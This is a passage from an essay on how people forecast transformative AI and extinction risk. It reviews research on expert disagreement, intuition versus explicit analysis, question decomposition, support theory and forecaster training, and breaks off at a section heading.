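Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the concerned participants were more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments help anyone forecast the future. Their answers about cruxes fit this pattern. If most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed that someone had found a theoretical way to make AI safe, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The skeptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous.

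This is the closest the study comes to finding that the two sides use different methods. But the skeptics also argued in steps. One said there were "many steps" between now and extinction, each with its own probability and many of them low, which is the reasoning behind Carlsmith's calculation. Both sides also reasoned from past cases. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often humans had caused such extinctions.

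The skeptics were wary of long arguments partly because probabilities shrink when multiplied. They also had reason to discount a long argument even if every step looked likely, because the argument as a whole could be wrong in a way nobody had noticed.

Karnofsky developed this idea in *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, a person considers what several perspectives imply about the decision and weighs them against each other. A perspective that rests on very uncertain guesses gets limited weight, however extreme its conclusion. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was better for generating ideas and discussing them openly, but he preferred cluster thinking for making the final decision, because a single mistake can ruin a chain of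 reasoning, while several unrelated perspectives are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

He was writing mainly about decisions, but the idea also applies to forecasts. Suppose a step-by-step argument gives a 40% chance of catastrophe, and someone's other perspectives average 0.5%. If that person gives the argument a tenth of the weight, the result is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 4.45%. If the argument gave 80% instead, the result would be only 8.45%.

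Cluster thinking doesn't easily produce the skeptics' final number, though. If one perspective gives 20%, the concerned group's median, and all the others give zero, an average of 0.12% requires a weight of only 0.6% on the first. A skeptic at 0.12% must therefore think the argument is almost certainly wrong, which is a much stronger claim than that long arguments are unreliable. Karnofsky doesn't prescribe a formula, and other ways of averaging allow somewhat more weight. A preference for cluster thinking also doesn't make someone a skeptic about AI. Karnofsky later gave transformative AI about even odds by 2060 and wrote the essays that the skeptics had to read.

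A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the difference comes from the positions people are defending. Nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, so a skeptic can simply point to the historical record. Someone who predicts a break with that record has to explain why the future will be different, which usually takes several steps. If this is right, the concerned group's preference for long arguments results from the disagreement and can't be its cause.

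Another commenter accepted the explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned side. This commenter said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever reason people have for making them, and that someone who wants to be right should usually avoid positions that are hard to argue for. The commenter also thought it was a very bad sign that the arguments hadn't persuaded people with excellent forecasting records. AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, the commenter added, because their work is among the most important in history if they are right.

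I expect the quality of each step in an argument to matter more than the number of steps. The skeptics' default has steps too, since it assumes that the conditions that kept people safe in the past will still hold once machines outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work. The skeptics themselves thought machines would probably reach that point by 2100.

To tell whether the two groups differ in method, researchers would need to compare how they argue about other subjects. If the concerned participants distrust long arguments about trade policy, for example, they may be making an unjustified exception for the one about AI. The institute lists this comparison as a question for further research, along with whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts.

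### Causal beliefs or views of history?

Two other studies look for the source of the disagreement in what people say and write, without bringing those people together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and break them into premises. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the premises on which they conflicted.

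Causal beliefs made up 40% of the underlying conflicts but 29% of the premises. Forecasts made up 26% of the conflicts and 11% of the premises. Facts about the present made up a much smaller share of the conflicts than of the premises, and values a somewhat smaller share. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

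The two sides used a similar mix of premises once the researchers controlled for topic, which counts against the idea that only one side reasons causally. Pessimistic arguments averaged 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. That fits the commenter's view that people who predict a break with the past have more to explain, but the difference is too small to explain much of the disagreement.

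In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue instead that people disagree about transformative AI mainly because they hold different views of history and "folk theories" of how technology develops. They trace the dispute to whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. In their view, anyone who thinks AGI is coming soon has to defend an answer to each of these questions, and those who call it inevitable rely on something closer to faith than science.

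Their first question doesn't explain the dispute in the adversarial collaboration, where the skeptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The third fits the dispute better, since the skeptics expected the world to keep changing slowly. Fisher and Severini also show that skeptics can lean too heavily on a theory of history. Theodore Modis, a critic of predictions of endless exponential growth, thinks growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005, he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72%. About 92% of Americans now use the internet, and the share is still rising.

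The two accounts overlap because a view of history can be a premise in a causal argument. LeCun's case depends partly on the claim that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy doubts that this pattern applies when a single failure could be final. Some of these views can be tested. For example, Fisher and Severini cite economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is directly relevant to whether progress will speed up.

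Neither study shows how the speakers arrived at their opinions. Fisher and Severini interpret published writing, and Koçak and colleagues say they analyse the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that led to their views. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, so the language models probably captured what the guests meant. But about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise, which the models filled in on the assumption that the argument was coherent. A guest who answered from a gut feeling and then looked for reasons would appear in the data much like one who had worked through every step.

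## When can expert intuition be trusted over explicit analysis?

A forecaster who answers from a gut feeling may be right, because some experts make very accurate snap judgments. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out which experts these are. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works. They agreed on most points, although they had expected to disagree.

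### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Klein's best-known subjects were firefighting commanders, who have no time to compare options. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and looked for another only if they saw a problem they couldn't easily fix. Kahneman and Klein explain this skill as recognition. After years of fighting fires, a commander senses that a building is about to collapse because it resembles others that collapsed, even if he can't say how.

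Recognition works only if the situation contains cues that reliably predict what happens next. Kahneman and Klein call such an environment "high-validity". The expert also has to learn the cues, which takes long practice and quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise develops only under particular conditions.

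Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers identified the cues by questioning them about particular cases. Some of these cues hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse sees many babies, and an infected baby soon develops obvious symptoms, so she quickly finds out whether her hunch was right.

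Stock pickers are in a much worse position. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Traders therefore get plenty of feedback but have no reliable cues to learn from it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

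Outcomes can be uncertain even when validity is high. A skilled poker player loses many hands, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones, so practice helps. People can also feel certain without having the skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and was convinced he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

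People who lack skill often still think of an answer, because they have unknowingly answered an easier question. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a university student who could read fluently at age four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people think of one about as impressive as her early reading, although early reading predicts grades only weakly. Someone asked when AI will transform society might similarly give a date based on how impressive they find the latest chatbot.

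### Highway engineers judging the same roads three ways

Comparing intuition with a mathematically correct answer cannot show that intuition is better, because the mathematical answer is the standard. In *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987), Kenneth Hammond and colleagues instead compared experts' intuition with the same experts' attempts at analysis. Their technical report, *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), describes the experiment in detail.

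In a study that took each participant about 20 hours, 21 highway engineers judged 40 stretches of two-lane road in rural Colorado for scenic appeal, safety and traffic capacity. They first judged the roads from film strips, which encouraged intuition because there was a lot to take in and no time to organise it. At least a week later, they judged the same roads from bar graphs of measured features such as lane width. Finally, each engineer wrote formulas for calculating the three qualities from those features.

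Hammond's team measured accuracy as the correlation between an engineer's judgments and the right answers, so a perfect set of judgments scores 1. The table shows how often an engineer did better with the film strips or the bar graphs than with his own formula. The last column compares the results of formulas containing mistakes with their results after the team corrected them, and a lower number means the mistakes distorted the results more.

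| Task | Right answer | Film or graphs beat formula | Formulas with mistakes | Median correlation, faulty and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic appeal | Ratings by 91 citizens | 3 of 21 | 8 | 0.997 |
| Safety | Accident rate over seven years | 11 of 21 | 7 | 0.715 |
| Capacity | Official engineering manual | 11 of 20 | 9 | 0.668 |

Hammond and colleagues correctly conclude that analysis isn't always superior in practice, but the formula was competing against two other methods. If all three had been equally accurate, one of the other two would have beaten the formula for about two-thirds of the engineers, or 14 of the 21. The formulas were beaten somewhat less often than that on safety and capacity, and far less often on scenic appeal. The formulas also came after the engineers had judged the same roads twice, and this practice may have made them more accurate.

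Some of the mistakes had large effects. One engineer meant to give the less important safety features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, so they counted most. His accuracy was 0.07, and his answers were off by an average of 44 on a scale he had meant to run from 0 to 32. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and his answers had a correlation of −0.57 with the truth. When the researchers corrected this and a smaller mistake, his accuracy rose to 0.88, and he went from the worst of the group to the best.

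Between a third and almost half of the formulas for each task contained a mistake, although Hammond's team had predicted that analysis would produce few errors but large ones. The mistakes were few only in the sense that an engineer made one in his formula rather than forty separate ones, and that one mistake affected his answers for all forty roads. But someone else can check a formula and find a stray minus sign, which isn't possible with an engineer's impression of a film strip.

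Mistakes don't fully explain the results, however. Hammond's team also used an equation that, when a weighted sum of the features captures most of what matters, is approximately

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ.

Rₑ measures how well the features predict the right answers, Rₛ measures how consistently an engineer weighs those features, and G measures how closely his weighting matches the best one. His accuracy is the product of the three. If G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.7, his accuracy is about 0.34. Writing the same judgments as a formula makes them perfectly consistent and raises his accuracy to 0.48. But if he can't put his knowledge into a formula well, and G falls to 0.5, his accuracy is only 0.30. No way of weighing the features can raise his accuracy above 0.6, the value of Rₑ.

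Consistency explains the surprising success of the formulas for scenic appeal. The engineers had never tried to calculate beauty, so most just added up the features. The citizens' ratings followed much the same pattern, but the formulas applied it consistently. When Hammond's team compared G alone, which removes the effects of inconsistency and slips, the film strips or bar graphs beat the formula for 14 of the 21 engineers instead of 3, as would be expected if the three methods were equally good. The formulas also relied partly on intuition, because the values for features such as colour and vegetation came from citizens who had watched the film strips.

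The safety task is the most relevant to forecasting because it was the only one where the right answer was a real-world outcome. On that task, the engineers' formulas and their less analytical judgments did about equally well.

### Does explaining a judgment make it worse?

The engineers' G could fall when they wrote formulas because people can't always put what they know into words. Some experiments suggest that trying to give reasons can also make people's judgments worse. In *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In another study, 243 students chose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every feature of every course both made choices further from expert opinion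 than a control group did.

Students who evaluated every feature came closer to modular analysis than those who gave reasons, because they judged the parts before the whole. Wilson and Schooler think evaluating every feature made the courses look more alike, while giving reasons drew attention to the wrong criteria. A better list of criteria might fix the second problem but not the first. In *Thinking too much or too little*, Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) later modified the procedure to re-examine what causes the effect.

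One could object that nobody is wrong to like a jam that experts dislike, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) looked at how satisfied people were with their choices afterwards. They argue that people often choose well enough if left alone, and that changing their minds because they analysed their reasons can have bad consequences.

Unlike judgments of taste, basketball forecasts can be checked against a result. In a 1999 study by Halberstadt and Levine, people who considered themselves basketball experts predicted games less accurately if they analysed their reasons. Basketball also provides the feedback that intuition needs. In *A Model for Predicting the Outcomes of Basketball Games*, Heit, Price and Bower (1994) told students the result after each prediction, and the students became surprisingly successful once they had learned the teams' relative strengths. The experts in the 1999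 study may therefore have had good intuitions that analysis disrupted.

They may also have given too much weight to details about particular teams. Tom Adams, who wrote a book on predicting the American college basketball tournament, thinks prediction contests reward statistical reasoning more than knowledge of basketball. If so, the problem is which reasons people think of, and a forecaster who starts from base rates might avoid it.

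The most extensive later work tests a related question, whether predicting details makes people worse at predicting the winner. Kelly's dissertation, *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (2014), reports 20 experiments in which 11,246 people made 388,642 predictions about sporting events. Some predicted only the winner, while others first predicted details such as the final score. Predicting details made people worse at predicting the winner of some games but not others, and Kelly could predict which games would be affected from the information people used when they thought about details.

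Reflection can also help. In three experiments in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit* (Hixon and Swann, 1993), people who had a chance to think about themselves showed more insight in several ways. For example, their ratings of themselves were closer to their friends' ratings of them.

These studies give a forecaster some reason to write down an overall estimate before breaking the question into steps, in case working through the steps displaces a useful intuition. They are weak evidence against modular causal analysis, because a student who explains a preference for one jam doesn't estimate linked probabilities or combine them by a rule. Someone whose first impression of AI's future isn't based on skill also has little to lose by examining it.

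### Why statistical rules beat clinicians

The best-known evidence against expert intuition comes from psychology and medicine. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The rules used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every case.

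A much larger review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies. Kahneman and Klein report that the rules did better in 63 of them, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. The rules had a large advantage at predicting college grades, throat infections and suicide attempts, among other things. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout recall telling a sympathetic colleague about one of the more startling results of this kind, and he didn't believe it.

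Such a rule is usually a weighted sum. To predict whether borrowers will repay their loans, for example, a bank can collect thousands of old loans, record each borrower's income, debts and other details, and have a computer find the weights that best separate those who repaid from those who didn't. It then applies the same weights to every new borrower. The rule can use cues too weak for a loan officer to notice, and it always gives borrowers with the same details the same score. The bank can also estimate how often the rule will be wrong by testing it on loans it didn't use to set the weights.

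Meehl and Grove's evidence is about rules fitted to outcomes, so it doesn't support causal models of transformative AI like Kokotajlo's, even though both methods can be called "analysis". There are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to estimate a model's weights. When Kokotajlo lowered his required time horizon, he had no record of earlier automated coders to check the new number against.

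Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for using a statistical rule: confidence that the right variables have been identified, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, an expectation that conditions will stay much the same, and enough benefit to justify the cost. Transformative AI does not meet most of these requirements. Forecasters define it in different ways, it has no close precedent, and an AI that speeds up research would change the conditions under which any rule was fitted.

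A 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg may seem to support the causal modellers, because its models weren't fitted to outcomes. Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then modelled each clinician by estimating how much weight they gave each scale. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models used no information that the clinicians lacked, so they must have been more accurate because they weighted the scales consistently.

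Goldberg estimated each clinician's weights from many diagnoses, so the clinician's random errors mostly averaged out. A forecaster who picks a parameter's value only once puts that day's error into the model, so Goldberg's result doesn't show that a forecaster's guesses become more accurate once they are in a model. Carlsmith, for example, multiplied the probabilities of six premises, and his estimate still varied with his mood. To get Goldberg's benefit, he would have to estimate each premise on many separate days, without remembering his earlier answers, and average the results. Averaging would still leave any lasting bias in place.

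### What this means for forecasts of transformative AI

AI researchers do have good conditions for learning some things. A researcher who tries a new way of training a small model may learn within days or even hours whether it worked. This can happen hundreds of times over a career, and the results are usually numbers. Such a researcher's intuition about which experiments will succeed could well deserve as much trust as a nurse's hunch about a baby.

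Forecasters of transformative AI don't get this kind of practice. A researcher who predicts in 2026 that it will arrive in 2047 gets at most one result, probably near the end of their career or after it. Those who expect automated coding by 2028 will find out sooner, but they also get only one result. Forecasters can learn from shorter forecasts, such as next year's benchmark scores, but these cover only part of the question.

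Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are highly skilled at some parts of their work but have no skill at others that look similar. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but not at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence, because people who get ample feedback on short-term judgments carry their confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An AI researcher who is usually right about the next experiment could easily be overconfident about the next twenty years.

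People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who was often right about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients. AI forecasters don't cause the outcome so directly, but they can also mistake an outcome for confirmation. Someone who expects AI to transform society soon may feel vindicated every time a benchmark score rises as predicted, but the skeptics in Rosenberg's study could have predicted the same rise, since they also expected powerful AI.

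All this is a good reason to distrust an AI expert's unexplained hunch about 2047, but it doesn't show that the expert should trust a model instead. In Hammond's equation, a low Rₑ limits the accuracy of both intuition and formulas. (The equation describes accuracy over many cases, so it applies to a set of long-range forecasts, not to a single date.) If the evidence available today is a weak predictor of when society will change, even the best possible model will often be wrong.

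Kahneman and Klein go further about political history, which they think is impossible to forecast over the long term. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Technology may be more predictable. The price of computing, for instance, has followed fairly steady trends, whereas a government's decision to halt AI development might depend on a single leader. A modular analysis lets a forecaster use a trend for computing prices and a wide range of outcomes for politics. Someone making a snap judgment may not notice that the two forecasts deserve different amounts of trust.

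This is an advantage, but the forecaster still has to judge how wide the range should be, and has had no more feedback on that than on the date itself. The same is true of most of the important inputs, such as how long a task AI must complete before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether people would regain control after a trillion-dollar failure. Splitting the question helps only if people are better at judging some of the parts than the whole, or if their errors on different parts tend to cancel. Researchers have tested this directly on questions whose answers they could check.

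## Does splitting a question into parts, or thinking longer, improve forecasts?

Splitting a question helps most when people have little idea of the answer but know something about the parts. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people guessed quantities the researchers had looked up. Fewer experiments have tested whether splitting improves probability estimates. The main data on how long forecasters think come from questions that stayed open for three or four months on average.

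### Dropouts and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities. About half answered directly. The rest estimated parts of each quantity, which were then combined into an answer using simple arithmetic. The people who chose the parts didn't know the right answers. The researchers measured the factor by which each answer was too high or too low, so if the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5.

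One question was how many students dropped out of American high schools in 1969. The correct answer is 2,690,000. Suppose one student guesses 500,000, which is off by a factor of 5.4. Another works through the four parts that Armstrong's team supplied:

- People living in the United States: 200 million.
- Share of them in school: 30%, or 60 million.
- Share of those in high school: 25%, or 15 million.
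- Share of those who dropped out: 8%, or 1.2 million.

The second answer is off by a factor of 2.2. These two students are invented, but their errors are typical of two of the three groups in the experiment. In the third group, students who used the parts did no better than students who guessed directly. One bad estimate of a part can easily cause this. For example, someone who put the dropout rate at 3% would get 450,000, off by a factor of 6.

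Splitting the question gave a smaller median error in 11 of 13 comparisons, and nine of those differences were statistically significant. It was particularly good at preventing very large errors. On a question about tobacco production, 64% of direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of estimates made by splitting the question.

Splitting tended to reduce errors most on the hardest questions, but the answers to these could still be useless. Two groups of students estimated how many postcards a Philadelphia radio station received in a contest between high schools for a free rock concert. The answer was 66.5 million. The groups' median errors were factors of 831 and 351 for direct guesses, and 148 and 185 for split estimates.

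Someone might assume, for example, that 5 million people live in the area, 6% of them are in high school, half of those take part, and each sends three postcards. That makes 450,000 postcards, which is too low by a factor of 148. The first three numbers may be reasonable, but if they are right, the average participant sent more than 400 postcards.

### How well must people know the parts?

When someone multiplies several estimates, the logarithms of their errors add, as they did for Carlsmith's premises. Let D be the typical error of a direct guess, measured as a logarithm, and let d₁ to dₙ be the typical errors of the parts. If the parts' errors are independent, splitting pays when

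d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ² < D².

If the errors all point the same way, the condition is stricter:

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ < D.

Suppose direct guesses are typically off by a factor of 20, and the question has four equally difficult parts. Splitting helps if people are off by less than a factor of 4.5 on each part when the errors are independent, or less than 2.1 when the errors are all too high or all too low. If direct guesses are off by a factor of only 1.8, those limits fall to 1.34 and 1.16. Splitting therefore helps people who already have a fairly good idea of the answer only if they know the parts very well.

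MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected splitting a question to help only when the number being estimated is both very large and uncertain, because people have little feel for such numbers. For example, the 1975 paper had misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and other papers in their field had repeated the figure without questioning it.

The study recruited 280 people to estimate ten quantities. The table shows the average factor (a geometric mean) by which each kind of estimate was off.

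| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct guess | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
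| Athletic shoes made per year, in pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones, although only half of the ten differences were individually statistically significant. How far off the direct guesses were predicts these results slightly better than the size of the number does. Splitting reduced the error for all five quantities on which direct guesses were off by a factor of more than 17, and increased it for four of the other five.

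MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy". They subtracted one error factor from the other to get this figure. Dividing them is more natural, and gives a median improvement of about fourfold. By the same calculation, split estimates were about 1.5 times worse on the small numbers.

The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can fail. People disagreed as much about each part as they did about the answer, and their errors were not independent. One part was the US population, which the researchers had assumed people would know, but the median estimate was off by a factor of almost two.

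A forecaster can't know in advance how wrong a direct guess about the future will be, so MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a trial with about 20 people. They advise against splitting the question if the direct guesses are closer together than the split estimates. But this rule would have failed on the question about car accidents, where splitting helped most. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, proportionally a narrower range than that of the split estimates, yet most of the direct guesses were far too low.

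Splitting also did not produce more answers that were nearly right. Across all ten questions, 11% of direct guesses and 9% of split estimates were within a tenth of the correct answer. People had expected 39% of direct guesses and 33% of split estimates to be that close, so those who split the questions were slightly less overconfident.

### Splitting ranges and probabilities

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, got a less favourable result. They asked people for a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single guess. Some gave five points on the distribution for the whole quantity, and others gave five points for each of its parts. Splitting didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people's middle estimates or the calibration of their distributions. It made no difference whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. According to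 MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants had found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so finding the parts easier doesn't guarantee a better answer.

One possible explanation is that giving five points for a quantity already makes people think harder than a quick guess does, which would leave less for splitting to improve. However, direct estimates tended to be too low and split estimates too high. If the same is true of other questions, a forecaster could benefit from averaging the two. For example, a direct estimate that is five times too low and a split estimate that is three times too high have a geometric mean only 1.3 times too low.

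An experiment on probabilities gave a better result for splitting. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. Suppose a student wants the probability that Peru has more people than Chile, and uses the size of their capitals as the related event. The student gives a 70% chance that Lima is bigger than Santiago. If it is, Peru has an 80% chance of being the more populous country, and if it isn't, a 40% chance. The result is

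0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

The students who used this method were more accurate, and also more consistent when they answered the same questions again. The calculation includes the case where the related event doesn't happen, so it counts routes to the outcome that a simple chain of required steps could miss. Averaging the two conditional estimates also cancels some of their random error. If each estimate varies by 10 percentage points and the related event is known to have a 50% chance, the result varies by about 7 points. Uncertainty about that chance reduces the gain.

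This kind of evidence is scarce for forecasts. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, found that researchers had rarely compared forecasts made in parts with those of a control group that judged the whole. The exceptions they cite involve time series. In one experiment, people extrapolated a series better after estimating its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. They also warn that splitting can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgments tire people out.

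A commenter on another version of the post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* pointed out that people who split a question usually think about it for longer, so even the improvements found in favourable experiments might come from the extra effort. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the control group the same time and make sure it was used.

### Listing the ways something could happen

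Yudkowsky argued that long chains of required steps push probabilities down. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes how another kind of splitting pushes them up. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how someone describes it. Each description has a certain amount of "support", which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

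s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for each description. A list of specific ways in which A could happen reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid. The list therefore has at least as much support as the general description, and usually more.

Suppose "an AI disaster" has a support of 1 in someone's mind and "no AI disaster" has a support of 9. The person's probability of disaster is 1/10, or 10%. Now suppose the first description is replaced with "an engineered disease, a war started by AI, a loss of control, or some other AI disaster". If that raises its support to 2, the probability becomes 2/11, or 18%, although the person has learned nothing new about AI. A list of ways to prevent a disaster might double the support for "no AI disaster" and bring the probability back to 10%.

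*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes a related problem, in which people's probabilities are biased toward equal shares for each listed event. It proposes that people start by giving every event on the list the same probability. If the list contains only disaster and no disaster, disaster starts at 50%. If it contains three kinds of disaster and one entry for no disaster, disaster starts at 75%. A person who believes the true chance is 5%, but moves only four-fifths of the way there from the starting point, will say 14% in the first case and 19% in the second.

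The same bias could lower the result of a chain like Carlsmith's, because leaning toward an equal split between true and false would pull the probabilities of even very likely premises toward 50%. A forecaster can therefore unintentionally raise or lower the total through the choice of what to list.

A probability estimate that rises after someone lists the ways an event could happen isn't necessarily less accurate, because the list may include a real route they had overlooked, as in the first section's worked example. A forecaster who lists the ways a disaster could happen can reduce the bias by also listing the ways it might not happen, and by checking whether the estimate changes when they combine several entries into one.

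### Forecasters who thought longer

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that first selected superforecasters, competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. They could revise their forecasts until each question closed. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years, when the project asked 199 questions.

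The project's Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they run from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, they are twice the scores described earlier. Someone who gave every outcome equal probability would have scored 0.53. The average participant scored 0.30.

The table shows how strongly four things were correlated with accuracy, and whether the project or the forecaster decided them.

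| | Correlation with accuracy | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 | The forecaster |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 | The forecaster |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | The project, at random |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | The project, at random |

People who spent longer on a question before answering were more accurate, but the time may not be the reason. Someone who enjoys politics will probably spend longer on the questions and also know more about them. Mellers and colleagues controlled for political knowledge, intelligence and several other things, including how often people revised their forecasts. The link between time and accuracy became much weaker but didn't disappear (standardised coefficient 0.13).

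The teams offer slightly better evidence, because the project assigned people to them at random. Team members spent longer on questions and were more accurate than people who worked alone. But they also shared news and criticised each other's reasoning, and either could have improved their forecasts without the extra time.

The link with revision was the strongest, but it is the least relevant to forecasts about distant events. Someone who revises a forecast the day before a question closes has seen nearly all the news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, this link disappeared, while the other links remained strong. Frequent revisers seem to have done well mainly because they kept up with events. Revising a forecast about 2050 in 2040 doesn't make today's forecast more accurate.

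### An hour of training

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed all four years of the project's training experiment. The project randomly assigned forecasters to receive either less than an hour of training or none.

In the first year, there were two kinds of training. One covered base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases. The other, which is closer to modular causal analysis, taught people to identify the main causes at work, question their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. Compared with untrained people, Brier scores were 10% better with the first kind and 11% better with the second, and the difference between the two was not significant. This is the closest these studies come to a randomised comparison of starting from past cases and starting from causes, but nobody checked how well people followed their training.

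In later years, the project combined the two kinds of training, and trained people did 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained people. These gains are consistent but small in absolute terms. In the fourth year, the average score improved from 0.38 to 0.35, which on a yes-or-no question is like assigning a probability of 58% instead of 56% to the outcome that happens.

Trained people didn't do better because they worked longer. In the fourth year, they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasts and written explanations, compared with 4.1 hours for untrained people, and the difference wasn't significant. In the first year, however, trained people made more forecasts per question, and Chang and colleagues attribute a small part of the benefit of training to this. That part probably wouldn't carry over to a single forecast about the distant future.

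The analysis left out anyone who answered 30 or fewer questions in a year, which could also bias the comparison despite random assignment. The first-year results cover 152 untrained people but only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If the groups started out about equal in size, more of the trained people dropped out or answered too few questions, and those who remained may have been more motivated. But the second-year groups were nearly equal, at 194 and 205 people, and the gain was largest that year.

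The project's evidence on base rates in particular is only correlational. In the fourth year, trained people could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in a forecast. When they ticked the box for comparison classes, their forecasts had an average standardised score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when they ticked no box (lower is better). But they may have ticked that box mostly when they knew of a good set of past cases.

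Such comparisons can mislead. Forecasts linked to another box, "post-mortem" (a review of what went wrong), had the worst average score, 1.04. Chang and colleagues think this is because people usually hold post-mortems after a bad forecast. The score is not evidence that reviewing mistakes makes forecasts worse.

### Questions decades away

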